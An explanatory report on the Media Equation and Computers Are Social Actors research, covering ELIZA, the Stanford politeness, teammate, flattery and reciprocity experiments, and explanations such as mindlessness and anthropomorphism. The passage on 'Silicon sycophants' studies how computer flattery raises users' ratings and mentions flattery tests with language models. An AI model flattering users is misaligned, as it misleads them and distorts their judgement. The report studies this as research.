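# Why people treat language models as social agents: the Media Equation and humanlike cues in chatbots

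## What the Media Equation claims

The Media Equation is the claim that people respond to computers, television and other media much as they respond to real people and real places. Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass, communication researchers at Stanford University, argued for it in their 1996 book *The Media Equation*. People who say that a computer has no feelings still behave towards it as if it did. The book describes volunteers who rated a computer more kindly when that same computer asked for the rating. When the researchers explained their prediction afterwards, every volunteer denied that they would ever change an answer to be polite to a machine.

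Research on the Media Equation's claim about computers is called Computers Are Social Actors, or CASA. It began with computers that displayed text on black-and-white monitors and now includes chatbots that write fluent prose on almost any subject. Findings from the early studies may not apply to these chatbots.

### ELIZA and its users

The puzzle predates the book. In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote ELIZA, a program that people could converse with by typing ordinary English sentences. It had 411 lines of code, according to Software Heritage's *ELIZA*. In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) explained how the program worked, hoping that readers would then stop being impressed by it.

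The program scanned each sentence from left to right for words in a dictionary of keywords and favoured the highest-ranked one it found. Each keyword came with templates for cutting a sentence into pieces and rules for turning some of the pieces into a reply. Given "It seems that you hate me", the program would pick out "you" and "me", keep whatever stood between them regardless of its meaning, and add a stock opening to produce "What makes you think I hate you". If it found no keyword, it printed an all-purpose remark or went back to something the user had typed earlier.

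Weizenbaum called a set of keywords and rules a script, and scripts could be swapped without changing the program. The famous DOCTOR script imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, whose technique is to keep the patient talking. The role suited a program with no knowledge of the world. If you tell a psychiatrist about a long boat ride and hear "Tell me about boats" in return, you assume that the psychiatrist has a reason for asking. Weizenbaum pointed out that the speaker supplies this assumption, along with the background knowledge and insight they then credit to the listener. People typing to DOCTOR supplied most of the understanding in the conversation in the same way.

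In *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, Weizenbaum (1967) told the well-known story of a secretary who had watched the work for a long time and knew that the program was a machine. She asked to try it, and after typing a few sentences she asked Weizenbaum to leave the room. In a 1976 book, quoted by Berry and Ciston (2024), Weizenbaum wrote that very short exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

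That anecdote is weak evidence, because someone typing about private troubles might want the boss out of the room for privacy, whatever they take the machine to be. Weizenbaum also reports that newcomers to DOCTOR were told to imagine a problem, pretend they were talking to a psychiatrist and never drop the role, so some of their involvement may have been compliance. Berry and Ciston, who work on the ELIZA archive, also have doubts about the record. The most reprinted conversation survives in several versions and shows signs of editing for publication, and for a time they wondered whether the women in Weizenbaum's accounts were composites. By August 2024 they were fairly sure they had found the secretary's name.

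Later writers called the reaction the ELIZA effect. The sociologist Sherry Turkle defined it as a tendency to treat responsive programs as more intelligent than they are. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described it as a readiness to see far more understanding in strings of symbols than is warranted. Some early users even thought ELIZA was human and were hard to convince otherwise. The Media Equation does not depend on such errors, because it concerns people who know what they are dealing with.

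### Four claims in one

Reeves and Nass drew on thirty-five studies of television, pictures and computers, and concluded with little hedging: "All people automatically and unconsciously respond socially and naturally to media." ("Naturally" refers to responses to the physical world, as when a viewer's attention jumps to a picture of something moving closer, and matters little for chatbots.) The book also insists that very simple media are enough to produce these responses. This makes four claims in all, and evidence can support one while contradicting another.

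First, the responses are social. A social response is behaviour or judgement towards a machine that follows a rule people normally use with one another, such as returning a favour or judging someone more kindly to their face. Pleading with a computer to give back a file is a weak example. Reeves and Nass distinguish their findings from such outbursts, which are over in an instant, whereas the politeness they measured lasted a whole session. The strength of the claim depends on who is stating it. The publisher's page for *The Media Equation* describes interactions with computers as "identical to real social relationships". If people are polite to a computer in an experiment, a familiar social rule may be at work, but showing that the treatment is identical would also require measuring how polite people are to a human in the same position.

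The responses are also supposed to be automatic, meaning that people neither decide on them nor notice them. Reeves and Nass concluded that interviews and surveys are a poor test, since participants cannot report what they are unaware of, so they turned to experimental comparisons and measures such as brain waves. They accepted that people can think their way around the response, but said that this takes effort, tends not to happen when people are tired or busy, and is hard to keep up. The exception is sensible, but it makes the theory hard to disprove, because a social response counts as support while the absence of one can be explained by saying that the participants were thinking. A result can count against the theory only if the experimenter says beforehand which participants will be thinking.

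The Media Equation also claims that people need few social cues to respond to a machine socially. A social cue is a feature, such as language, turn-taking, a voice or a name, that people normally encounter in other people. In *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century*, Lombard and Xu (2021) distinguish the cue, which the machine displays, from the signal, which is what the perceiver makes of it. For example, a smiling face is a cue, and the emotion someone reads into it is a signal. The computer in Reeves and Nass's first politeness experiment displayed text and some buttons, with no voice, picture or icon. Reeves and Nass thought this was close enough to a human being to set off "rich scripts for social interaction". A social script, which is unrelated to ELIZA's scripts, is a learned routine for handling a familiar kind of situation, such as a lesson with a tutor.

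Lombard and Xu give text less weight than Reeves and Nass do. They count a face, eye gaze, gestures, a human-sounding voice and a humanlike or animal-like shape as primary cues, each sufficient by itself to evoke a social response. They count language as a secondary cue, which is not sufficient by itself, because its effect depends so much on the wording. For example, they suggest that a water bottle labeled "drink me" may draw more of a social reaction than one labeled "drink it". But they also hold that the ability to respond to a user should be enough on its own, so they disagree with Reeves and Nass less about chatbots than about static text such as labels.

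The boldest claim is that everyone responds to media socially. Reeves and Nass open their book by rejecting the obvious excuses (children are young, novices lack experience, busy people are distracted, experts find it a handy metaphor). They report the same responses in every group they tested, including children, college students, business people and technology experts. *Social and Natural Interfaces* (Nass and Reeves, 1997) again refers to "all people". For the politeness experiments, Reeves and Nass chose people who used computers daily, many of whom wrote programs, because they thought such people were the most likely to know better. This was a good choice because it makes ignorance an unlikely explanation, but it does not establish that experts respond as strongly as novices. Finding the responses in "every group we have tested" also does not show that everyone has them.

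### Social responses without belief

Reeves and Nass do not claim that people believe computers are human. They reserve the word anthropomorphism for that mistaken belief, call it rare and deny that it explains their results. Nass had earlier used the word more loosely. *Computers Are Social Actors* (Nass, 1992), an abstract for a talk, says that experienced users who apply social rules to computers "exhibit anthropomorphism".

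Others use "anthropomorphism" more widely. In a 2014 definition quoted by the blog The Team W, the psychologists Adam Waytz, Joy Heafner and Nicholas Epley describe it as attributing distinctively human characteristics to nonhumans, particularly rational thought and conscious feeling. This report uses the wider sense from here on because it is more useful for chatbots. The wider sense also weakens the book's denial, because a person can know that a program is software and still suspect that it feels slighted. Evidence that participants did not mistake the computer for a human therefore doesn't settle whether they anthropomorphised it.

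"Social actor" is similarly ambiguous. In CASA, the term describes how people treat a computer. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) applies it to language models in an older sociological sense, meaning anything whose behaviour influences the behaviour of others within a social system. The paper adds that the term, used this way, implies neither consciousness nor moral agency.

### The research recipe

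Reeves and Nass describe their method as a seven-step recipe, which they admit simplifies it somewhat. The researcher picks a finding from the social-science literature about how people treat one another and looks up the rule that summarizes it, such as that people like those who praise them, even when the praise is undeserved. In that rule, the researcher then replaces the person who gives the praise with a computer, which yields the prediction that people will like computers that flatter them.

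The researcher also replaces a person with a computer in the experiment. If a human tutor praised students in the original study, a computer tutor does so in the new one. The researcher runs the experiment, analyses the data by the same standards as before, and compares the outcome with the original. A matching result is evidence for the Media Equation. Finally, the researcher draws implications, many of them for designers.

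The recipe is useful because it gives a prediction before the data come in, usually one that most people would expect to fail, and because psychology has a century of findings to try it on. But it compares the new results with a published study, so it doesn't require a group of participants who deal with a human under the new conditions. It also inherits any flaws in the original finding, and two experiments can produce similar results for different reasons.

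Paul Dourish, a researcher at Apple, made the last of these points early on in a review of *The Media Equation*. He questioned whether the results supported the conclusion, not the results themselves. In one experiment, people watched the same news and entertainment segments on television sets with different signs. Those who saw the news on a "news television" rated it as more informative and objective than those who saw it on a "news and entertainment television". Reeves and Nass interpreted this as people extending to a machine the trust they place in experts. Dourish thought it looked more like a fact about American broadcasting. A second experiment suggested that the viewers had specialist networks in mind, and Reeves and Nass concluded that the relevant medium was the network. Dourish thought this underestimated the viewers, who might have been using what they knew about how the news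 business works.

The objection is strong against the television experiment, where the signs carried information that a sensible viewer could use. It is weaker against the politeness experiment, where everyone worked with identical machines and the only difference was which machine asked for the rating. Lombard and Xu object more generally that CASA describes a series of findings but lacks explicit propositions for researchers to test and refine. The recipe makes it easy to produce another experiment but offers little help in predicting when one should fail.

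### From the desktop to the chatbot

A chatbot today is a conversational system that runs on a large language model, a neural network trained on vast amounts of human writing to predict how a text continues. Further training, known as post-training, turns this text predictor into an assistant with a set manner. A chatbot's replies take account of the conversation so far, whereas the computer in the politeness experiment only seemed to adapt to the user. Participants heard that it would choose facts to suit what they already knew, but everyone got the same facts in the same order. A chatbot also writes in the first person and can apologise, joke or encourage, and many chatbots have a name and a voice. Nass later listed cues that may prompt people to be polite, including language, a voice, a face, signs of emotion, interactivity, apparent engagement with the user and the filling of a social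 role. A 1990s desktop computer offered two or three of these cues, and a text chatbot can offer most of them.

Designers no longer have to write those cues by hand, as Weizenbaum did with DOCTOR. Natale and Depounti (2024), in *Artificial Sociality*, argue that deep learning systems now model human social behaviour automatically, using large amounts of data about people. In their account, these systems appear social and users project social meaning onto that appearance, which is close to what Weizenbaum said about the boat ride. Natale and Depounti also distinguish this appearance from anthropomorphism, since a chatbot can openly present itself as a machine and still be a social partner, and some users may enjoy the exchange because the partner is not human.

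Taken strictly, the Media Equation gives little reason to expect these extra cues to matter. If plain text already triggers the full social response, richer cues can add little, and Reeves and Nass found that a voice made people no more polite than text did. Recent work on chatbots tends to assume that extra cues do matter. *The Artificial Personality Model* (2026) treats the core assumption of CASA as still valid, with possible limits for desktop PCs. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) starts from a failed replication on desktop computers and asks which configurations of a computer "make it a social actor again". By using the word "again", the paper gives up the claim that minimal cues are enough, at least for ordinary desktops, but keeps the other three claims.

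## The Stanford experiments on computers in the 1990s

Most of the early evidence for CASA came from Nass's laboratory at Stanford. In each experiment, a student works with a computer and then rates it or does something for it. One detail differs between groups, while the information stays the same. *Are people polite to computers?* (Nass et al., 1999) is the journal account of the best-known experiment, which concerns politeness.

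### The politeness experiment

The experiment tests whether people apply a social rule to computers. When someone asks about their own performance, people give kinder and less varied answers than when a third party asks the same question. Reeves and Nass illustrate the rule with Ed Koch, a mayor of New York who liked to ask voters how he was doing. A voter tells Koch in person that he is doing fine but may be less kind when a newspaper's pollster calls that evening, and the pollster will hear a wider range of opinions. If people extend the rule to machines, a computer that asks about itself should get higher and less varied ratings.

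Heyselaar (2023) described the procedure in detail in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, which repeated the experiment and found no politeness. The experiment began with tutoring. The computer displayed 20 facts about American culture, such as the percentage of teenagers who kiss on the first date, and after each one the participant rated on a three-point scale how much they already knew about it. The researchers pretended that the program tailored the facts to each person, hoping that people would feel they were interacting with it and not just reading.

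Participants then took a test of 12 multiple-choice questions with five options each, supposedly drawn at random from 5,000. One question asked what percentage of Americans marry their high school prom date. Participants wrongly thought that each question had a correct answer.

The computer then scored the test one question at a time, marking each answer right or wrong and then praising its own teaching. After a right answer, it displayed text saying that the computer had provided very useful facts and that "this computer performed extremely well". It marked the same 8 answers right for everyone, so everyone read the same praise. The praise was meant to make clear which opinion of the computer would be polite.

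Finally, participants evaluated the computer. A third answered the questions on the machine that had taught them, a third on an identical machine elsewhere, and a third on paper. They rated how well adjectives such as "competent", "friendly" and "fair" described the tutoring and the scoring. The researchers combined the 21 ratings into a single index.

The researchers also removed nearly everything that might make the computer seem like a person. The program had no pictures or sound. It called itself "this computer", never "I", addressed the participant as "you" rather than by name, and used no language that suggested a self or emotions. A chatbot that says "I'd be happy to help" uses both "I" and emotional language, which this program avoided.

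The participants were 30 Stanford undergraduates, ten in each condition. The average index score was 5.6 out of 10 when participants answered on the computer they were rating and 4.5 when they answered on the other computer. Heyselaar gives the effect size as an omega-squared of 0.36, so the choice of machine accounted for about a third of the variation in scores. That is a very large effect for social psychology, though even the politer group gave ratings near the middle of the scale.

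The ratings also varied less when the computer asked about itself. The standard deviation within each group, averaged over the 21 items, was 2.0 for participants who answered on the same computer and 2.5 for those who answered on the other one. This fits the prediction, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because the statistical test treated the items as 21 separate observations. All of them came from the same ten people per group, so one or two harsh raters could widen the spread on every item.

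Nass et al. found that people also gave lower and more varied ratings on a paper questionnaire than on the same computer. Each comparison has a weakness. People may answer differently on paper, which is why Heyselaar left this condition out. People who change computers have to get up and move, and early critics wondered whether the second machine's position had affected the answers. But its position would not easily explain a result that also appears on paper, so the two comparisons together are more convincing than either one alone.

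Reeves and Nass give a slightly different account in their book, where the first run had 22 people and only the two computer conditions, and the same-computer group gave more positive ratings on 20 of the 22 adjectives. They added the paper questionnaire in a second experiment to answer the critics. In both accounts, the famous result comes from about ten people per group.

They also report that no participant guessed the experiment had anything to do with politeness, which counts against the idea that people were trying to please the researchers. Nobody said they had been thinking of the programmer either, though later researchers pursued that explanation. Reeves and Nass concluded that companies should not use a computer that has just demonstrated a product to collect opinions about it.

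In a later version, another 30 people heard the facts and the self-praise in a recorded human voice from a small speaker. According to Reeves and Nass, one group then gave its opinion to the same voice that had taught it, a second group to another machine with a different voice, and a third on a paper form. The results had the same pattern as before. But the voice and the machine changed together, so this version cannot show whether people were being polite to the computer or to its voice.

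### Praise from another machine

Another experiment varied the voice and the computer separately to test the rule that praise from someone else counts for more than self-praise. Nass and three colleagues reported it in *Anthropomorphism, Agency, & Ethopoeia* (1993), and a journal article by Nass, Steuer, Henriksen and Dryer followed in 1994. Participants were again tutored, took a test and heard an evaluation of the tutor. This time the evaluation contained either praise or criticism, in either the tutor's voice or a different one, and came from either the same computer or a second one.

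The participants were used to computers, and they judged them by three rules that people apply to one another. They considered praise of others more valid and friendlier than self-praise, and criticism of others less friendly than self-criticism. They identified each party by its voice rather than its machine, so they treated two voices on one machine as two parties, and praise from the same voice on a second machine as self-praise.

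This is hard to explain as ordinary good sense. Dourish could argue that viewers of a "news television" were using what they knew about broadcasting, but two recordings in one computer are no more independent than one. A participant might have thought the second voice belonged to a separate program, which would justify giving its opinion slightly more weight, but the same laboratory had obviously supplied both.

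### Computers as teammates

People who consider themselves part of a team tend to see their teammates as similar to themselves, cooperate with them and give more weight to their opinions. Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996), in *Can computers be teammates?*, tried to create such a team from one student and one computer. They gave 56 undergraduates the Desert Survival Problem, in which people rank twelve objects, such as a flashlight and two quarts of vodka, by how important they are for surviving in a desert. Each student ranked the objects alone, exchanged typed comments about each one with a computer, and then ranked them again.

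The program produced the computer's opinions by rearranging the student's own ranking according to a fixed rule, so that an object the student had put second, for example, always came fifth on the computer's list. Every student therefore faced the same amount of disagreement. The computer's comments about the objects were also the same for everyone.

The researchers tried two ways of making a student and a computer into a team, both of which had worked with people. To test a shared label, they told half of the students that they belonged to the "blue team" along with the "blue computer", and told each of the others that they were a "blue individual" working with a "green computer". To test a shared fate, they told half of the students that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer, and the others that the researchers would judge them on their own work alone. Combining the two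 treatments gave four groups of 14 students.

The shared fate had the intended effect on every measure. Students who expected a joint evaluation felt more like part of a team, saw the computer as more similar to themselves and described themselves as more cooperative and more open to influence. They also thought its information was better and friendlier, although it was identical in all conditions. In addition to these self-reported effects, they moved their final rankings closer to the computer's (F = 10.80, p < 0.001).

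The label had no detectable effect on any measure. Nass and colleagues doubted that the sample was too small or the label too weak, since their label was stronger than many that had worked in studies of people. They suggested that a label might also fail between two people who had been told they did not depend on each other. That is reasonable, and they could have tested it by pairing some students with human partners. Without such a group, the label may equally have failed because people treat computers differently from how they treat each other.

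The success also has a less social explanation. A student who will share a computer's evaluation has a practical reason to read its comments carefully and to hope that they are good. The measures also overlap, so they provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. Two of the three questions in the index of cooperation, about wanting to reach agreement and responding to suggestions, also appeared in the index of openness to influence.

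### Flattery, favours and confidences

Flattery is a good test of the Media Equation because it should fail with anyone who knows that the praise is empty. In *Silicon sycophants*, Fogg and Nass (1997) had 41 people work with a computer on a cooperative task. The computer gave one group praise that they took to be sincere, another group only generic comments, and a third group flattery, meaning praise that they knew was unrelated to what they had done.

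The flattered group was in a better mood than the group that got generic comments, thought they had performed better, and rated the interaction and the computer more positively. They responded about as well as the people who got sincere praise, but with about 14 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between sincere praise and flattery. Pleasant words may also improve someone's mood without any social rule being involved. The higher ratings of the computer fit a social response better, but people in a good mood also tend to rate most things more generously. Researchers have since tested flattery with language models, which can praise specific things the user wrote.

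All of these outcomes were self-reports. The same two researchers measured behaviour in an experiment on returning favours, *How Users Reciprocate to Computers* (Fogg and Nass, 1997). Seventy-six people first used a computer to find information, apparently through a web search. The results were very useful for half of them and mediocre for the rest. They could then help a computer by comparing colours on the screen, supposedly so that it could build a palette to match human vision, and could do as many comparisons as they liked. Half of each group used the same computer as before, and half used an identical one.

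After a useful search, people completed an average of 11.0 comparisons on the same computer and 5.9 on a different one. They also spent longer on the task on the same computer (104 seconds versus 60) and were more accurate. After a poor search, people made more mistakes on the same computer than on a different one. Fogg and Nass called this retaliation, but they reported it only for accuracy and mood, not for the number of comparisons.

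This appears to be the strongest result of these experiments, because people gave a machine time and effort that it could not return. The experiment also had a control that the politeness experiment lacked. If people simply worked harder when they stayed with the same computer, those whose computer had done a poor search should have worked harder too. However, the report's statistics need some caution. One comparison has a t value of 14.60, which for groups of 19 would put the two averages nearly five standard deviations apart. That is implausible for an experiment of this kind. The report also lists two degrees of freedom for an interaction that has only one in a two-by-two design. Nass later wrote that people in Japan would also return the favour to a second computer if it was the same brand, so where people live may affect whom or what they feel indebted to.

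People also reveal more about themselves to someone who has already revealed something, and when the questions start small and gradually become more personal. Moon (2000), in *Intimate Exchanges*, found that both reciprocity and gradual questioning affected how likely people were to tell a computer intimate things. The computer disclosed facts about itself as a machine, such as how fast it could run. In a second experiment, such an exchange also affected how people behaved as consumers in later interactions.

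Like the colour task, Moon's experiments measured what people gave the computer as well as what they thought of it. The finding is about which approach leads people to disclose more, and it does not imply that they would tell a computer as much as they would tell a person.

### Personality in text and in speech

People tend to like others whose personality resembles their own. In *Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?*, Nass, Moon and colleagues (1995) tested whether this applies to computers, using 48 people who had scored as dominant or submissive on a standard questionnaire. Half of each group worked on a problem with a dominant computer and half with a submissive one. The dominant computer made assertions, gave commands, expressed high confidence and always went first. The submissive one asked questions, made suggestions, expressed low confidence and always went second. Both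 computers gave the same information, which the researchers had written in advance.

People recognised the difference, rating the first computer as more dominant and the second as more submissive. They did not rate either one as warmer or more competent overall, but people whose computer shared their personality type found it more competent (F = 11.60, p < 0.001) and somewhat warmer (F = 4.28, p < 0.05). They were also more satisfied with the interaction and thought they had done better themselves. People gave these ratings on paper, which was sensible given the politeness results.

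Nass and colleagues concluded that a computer needs no artificial intelligence to have a personality. That is true if "personality" means a style that people recognise and react to. But the study covered only one dimension of personality, and it changed the wording and the order of turns together, so either could have caused the effect. People may also simply prefer phrasing that resembles their own, without thinking of the source as having a character.

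Nass and Kwan Min Lee extended the idea to synthetic speech in 2001 and dealt with part of this objection. Extroverted and introverted participants visited a bookselling website where an obviously artificial voice described the books. Nass and Lee made the voice sound extroverted or introverted by adjusting its pitch, pitch range, loudness and speed. Participants recognised the voice's personality, and when it matched their own, they liked the voice and the reviews more, trusted the reviewer more and were more inclined to buy the book.

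It made no difference whether the artificial voice sounded like the participants' own voices. Only a match with their personality did. So people were not just responding to a familiar sound, and they seem to have heard something like a character in an obviously artificial voice. A second experiment, on an auction website, found the same preference for similarity, and also found that people preferred a voice whose personality matched that of the text it was reading.

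### Gendered voices

Some of the rules that people apply to computers are less harmless than politeness. Nass, Moon and Green (1997) tested whether people would apply gender stereotypes to a computer when its voice was the only hint of gender. A computer with a recorded male or female voice taught 40 participants about a stereotypically male topic (computers and technology) and a stereotypically female one (love and relationships). A second computer with a different voice then praised the teaching.

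People found the praise more convincing in a male voice. They rated the female-voiced tutor more informative than the male-voiced one about love and relationships, but less informative about technology. Afterwards they all said that male-voiced and female-voiced computers were no different and that it would be ludicrous to stereotype a machine. The researchers had not deceived anyone about where the voices came from. But a recorded voice belongs to a real man or woman, so people were responding less purely to a machine here than when they reacted to plain text in the politeness experiment.

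The result may also be out of date. Jones and Zellou (2024), in *Voice accentedness, but not gender, affects social responses to a computer tutor*, tested the same idea with 85 American students, using new facts on the same two topics and modern synthetic voices in an app called TutorBot. The voice's gender did not affect how students rated the tutor or how much they remembered. However, students rated voices with a Spanish accent as less competent, knowledgeable and helpful than voices with an American accent.

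The accented voices don't seem to have been harder to follow, since students who heard them remembered the facts about as well as the others did, and the text was also on the screen. Most likely, these students still judged a machine by its voice, but the gender stereotype had weakened among them or was too faint for the experiment to detect. If so, a social response to a computer can disappear because people have changed how they treat each other, even though their attitude to computers has not changed. Researchers who fail to replicate such a response therefore need to check whether people still respond that way to each other.

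### Small groups and missing humans

A strength of the designs is that the computer usually gave the same information in every condition. In the teammate study, for example, the comments were equally friendly in every condition, so they cannot explain the friendlier ratings. The experiments also tested many social rules, and the predicted result appeared for most of them.

However, the groups were small. The politeness experiment had 10 people per condition, the personality study 12 and the teammate study 14, which is typical. The favours experiment had the most, with 19. Heyselaar calculated that an experiment of this type needs 64 people per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. With 10 per condition, the effect must be more than twice as large to have the same chance of being detected. When small experiments do find an effect, they tend to overestimate its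 size, because an estimate close to the true size would not have reached statistical significance.

A long run of successes with groups this small could mean that the effects were enormous, or that laboratories mostly published the experiments that worked. The one clear failure in the set, the blue-team label, appeared in a paper whose other manipulation had succeeded. The participants were mostly students, many from a single American university, which is a narrow basis for a claim about all people.

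Most of the outcomes were questionnaire ratings. Reeves and Nass distrusted what people say about their own reactions, but using ratings only partly conflicted with this, because they compared the ratings of different groups and did not ask anyone to explain them. Participants lose nothing by giving a kinder rating, however, so the revised desert rankings, the colour comparisons and the disclosures to Moon's computer are better evidence that social rules affect what people do.

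The most serious gap is that the research recipe does not require a human comparison group. Reeves and Nass wrote that participants gave computers "the same polite treatment that they would give to another human", but no group in the politeness experiment had a human tutor. Participants rated the computer about one point higher when it asked about itself. If a human tutor had gained three points in the same way, the politeness toward the computer would still be real, but much weaker than politeness between people. The teammate and flattery studies also lacked a human comparison group.

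Reeves and Nass's own chapter on politeness suggests that people treat computers differently from other people. They mention good evidence, from direct comparisons, that people are more truthful about sensitive topics with a computer than with another person, and they used it to show how surprising politeness to a computer would be. Shechtman and Horowitz (2003), in *Media Inequality in Conversation*, later compared the two in typed conversation and also found that people behave differently with computers and with people.

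## Explanations of social responses without belief

Volunteers in the Stanford experiments were polite to computers and returned their favours, yet they insisted that a machine deserved neither. In *Machines and Mindlessness*, Nass and Moon (2000) explained both facts by proposing that people respond to computers mindlessly, meaning that a few cues set off the response without the person considering whether it fits the case. Someone who responds this way need not believe anything false about computers, only fail to use what they know.

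### Mindlessness

A cue first brings a social category to mind. In the politeness experiment, the lesson and the test suggested a tutor. The category then activates a script, and the script for a tutor who asks how the lesson went is to say something kind. Because the script already supplies a response, the person has no reason to think further and overlooks that it doesn't suit a tutor with no feelings to hurt. Participants could have said at once, if asked, that the tutor had no feelings.

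Nass and Moon sorted the Stanford findings along these lines. When people stereotype a computer by its voice, or identify with an on-screen agent of their own ethnicity, they overuse social categories. Politeness and reciprocity are overlearned behaviours, which people have practised so often that they do them without thinking. The higher ratings for the "news television" show premature commitment, because viewers formed an opinion from a label and never reconsidered it.

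The idea of mindlessness comes from the psychologist Ellen Langer. In Langer's best-known experiment, someone asked people at a photocopier to let them go first "because I have to make copies". People agreed about as often as they did when given a real reason, as though they had noticed that there was a reason but not what it was. When the request was larger and agreeing would take more time, the empty reason no longer made people more likely to agree. Langer and Mihnea Moldoveanu later described mindless people as responding to the present through a "frozen" earlier understanding of it, in a passage quoted in the blog post *Mindfulness and Mindlessness*.

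The photocopier result is awkward for CASA because people stopped responding mindlessly when the response took effort. Mindlessness explains the politeness experiment well, since giving a kind rating takes no effort. It explains the favours experiment less well, because people comparing colours for a computer had plenty of time to wonder why they were doing it.

Nass and Moon also said that an object must display "enough cues" to trigger a mindless response, but not how many. *Deep mind in social responses to technologies* (Xu, Chen and Huang, 2022) quotes their admission that CASA "fails to pinpoint precisely when and why mindless behavior will occur". Lombard and Xu proposed that mindless responses are most likely when a machine displays many high-quality cues, such as a face and a human voice. On their account, when cues are few, as when drivers name their cars, people must be attributing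 human qualities on purpose. By that rule, the most famous mindless response, in the politeness experiment, was unlikely because the computer displayed only plain text.

### Old brains

Reeves and Nass had already suggested that people might respond to media this way because, for nearly all of the 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed, anything that behaved socially was a person. In their account, brains that responded at once were always right, so they didn't need a way to check. "Modern media now engage old brains," Reeves and Nass wrote. They describe how the entertainer Shari Lewis took the hand puppet Lamb Chop to a congressional hearing on television violence. After the puppet made a statement, a senator asked Lewis whether she agreed with it, and none of the senators laughed right away.

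The premise that humans were the only social company around is too strong, because people have lived for thousands of years with dogs, which beg, play and greet their owners. The argument also works better for faces and eyes than for text. Infants respond to facial expressions, and Lombard and Xu mention a finding that twelve-month-olds will follow a robot's gaze, so an evolved response to these cues is plausible. But writing is only about five thousand years old, and a typed sentence can act as a social cue only because readers have learned that sentences come from people.

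Evolution also cannot explain why someone types "thank you", or why people in Japan would repay a second computer of the same brand. It might explain a general readiness to treat things as social, while learned scripts explain what people then do. If the responses come from evolution, decades of computer use should change them little, but people can replace a learned script, perhaps with one specific to machines.

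Lombard and Xu stretch the evolutionary argument much further. They find a social element even in a hammer, because they count using one as cooperation between a person and a tool. They also argue that treating machines differently from humans does not refute the theory, since people treat children differently from strangers too. With "social" defined this broadly, it is hard to think of any behaviour that would count against the theory.

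### A person behind the machine

Users' politeness to a computer may not be mindless. Somebody wrote the sentence "this computer performed extremely well", and users may be polite to that person through the program, as they would be in a letter. This explanation concerns source orientation, meaning whom or what a user takes to be speaking. If users are addressing the programmer, their behaviour should depend on what they think of the programmer, and it should stop if they learn that no such person exists.

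Sundar and Nass (2000), in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, tested whether people who respond socially to a computer are responding to its programmer. In the first of two studies, everyone had the same interaction with a computer, but the researchers told one group that they were dealing with computers and another that they were dealing with the software's programmers. If people already had the programmer in mind, mentioning the programmer should have changed nothing, but the two groups responded differently. The second study replaced the programmer with a hypothetical "networker", a person elsewhere on the network, and the groups differed again. Sundar and Nass concluded that people respond to the computer as a source in its own right.

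The studies are good evidence that users do not normally have a definite programmer in mind. They are weaker evidence against the vaguer idea that users faintly sense that somebody made the program, because telling people to think of programmers would sharpen that sense and could change their answers. The result also weakens the case for the Media Equation. The groups differed only in their supposed partner but responded differently, so people did not treat a computer exactly as they treated a human.

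The programmer explanation is weaker for chatbots because no programmer writes the individual replies. A user who wants to be polite to a human can only be thinking of the company or the people who trained the model.

Participants might instead be responding to the experimenter as the person behind the machine. Volunteers usually want a study to go well and look for hints about what the experimenter wants from them. The psychologist Martin Orne called these hints demand characteristics in the 1960s. A computer that praises its own teaching and then asks for a rating gives a fairly obvious hint that the rating should be high. Participants did not guess the hypothesis, but volunteers can try to help without knowing it.

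If people treat machines socially only to please an experimenter, they should stop when no experimenter is present. Clark and Fischer (2023), in *Social robots as depictions of social agents*, describe a study in which members of the public exchanged typed messages with a robot receptionist at the entrance to a university building. About half began with a greeting, and the rest went straight to their question. Those who greeted the robot were also more polite, made more small talk and revealed more about themselves. A wish to please the experimenter may well have inflated the laboratory results, but it is a poor explanation for why passers-by greeted the robot.

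### Mindful and mindless anthropomorphism

Nass and Moon rejected the idea that social responses come from anthropomorphism in the narrow sense of a "thoughtful, sincere belief that the object has human characteristics". If that belief caused the responses, people who hold it more firmly should respond more strongly. People who respond socially should also admit to it when asked, but the Stanford volunteers did not.

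Kim and Sundar (2012), in *Anthropomorphism of computers*, asked whether people anthropomorphise without thinking about it. They varied how interactive a health website was and whether it had a humanlike agent. They measured mindful anthropomorphism by asking participants directly whether the site seemed humanlike, natural or lifelike, and mindless anthropomorphism by asking how well words such as "likable", "sociable", "friendly" and "personal" described it. Participants denied that the site was humanlike but described it in personal terms, which Kim and Sundar took as evidence of mindless anthropomorphism.

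The second set of questions probably does not measure mindless responses. Xu and colleagues point out that a participant may consider carefully whether a website is likable before answering. People also call software friendly when they mean that it is easy to use. Kim and Sundar acknowledged that they had asked about the agent on the site rather than the site itself, so some participants may have been accurately describing a cartoon person.

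Xu and colleagues tried to avoid direct questions. They recruited 1,177 people online and kept the 834 who passed their attention checks. Each participant saw 19 random pairs drawn from 14 technologies, including hardcover books, televisions and humanoid robots, and rated how much the two in each pair differed in trustworthiness and in the feeling of dealing with a social being. Half of the participants first ticked which social cues and signals on a list each technology could present. The others did the comparisons first. The researchers reasoned that if the second group's comparisons matched the first group's, people must take social cues into account without prompting.

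The two sets of comparisons matched closely, with correlations of 0.94 for social presence and 0.90 for trust. Xu and colleagues concluded that mindlessness explains social responses better than mindful anthropomorphism does. But the groups would also have matched if everyone had thought carefully, since people can see without a checklist that a robot is more like company than a book is. The participants also compared devices in a questionnaire rather than interacting with them, so the study did not observe any social response that could have been mindless.

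If people respond socially to a machine because it seems human, making it seem more human should strengthen the response. Lombard and Xu describe an experiment by Eun-Ju Lee in which cartoon characters made a computer more socially attractive and trustworthy but did not make its flattery more effective. That counts against anthropomorphism as a complete explanation, although the flattery may already have had its full effect without the characters.

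### Making sense of a machine

Nass and Moon expected nearly everyone to respond socially, whereas Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007) observed that anthropomorphism varies a great deal and set out to explain who does it and when. The first of the three factors in their theory is knowledge. People know far more about being human than about being anything else, so they use this knowledge to interpret other things, especially when a humanlike feature brings it to mind. The other two factors are motives. People anthropomorphise more when they need to understand or predict something, and when they lack social connection.

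In *Making Meaning by Seeing Human*, Waytz traces the need to understand to a broad desire for control and predictability. The theory makes three predictions that do not follow from mindlessness. An erratic machine should seem more human than a reliable one, because people have a greater need to understand it. Lonely people should anthropomorphise more than people with plenty of company, and people who know how a machine works should do so less, because they have other knowledge to use.

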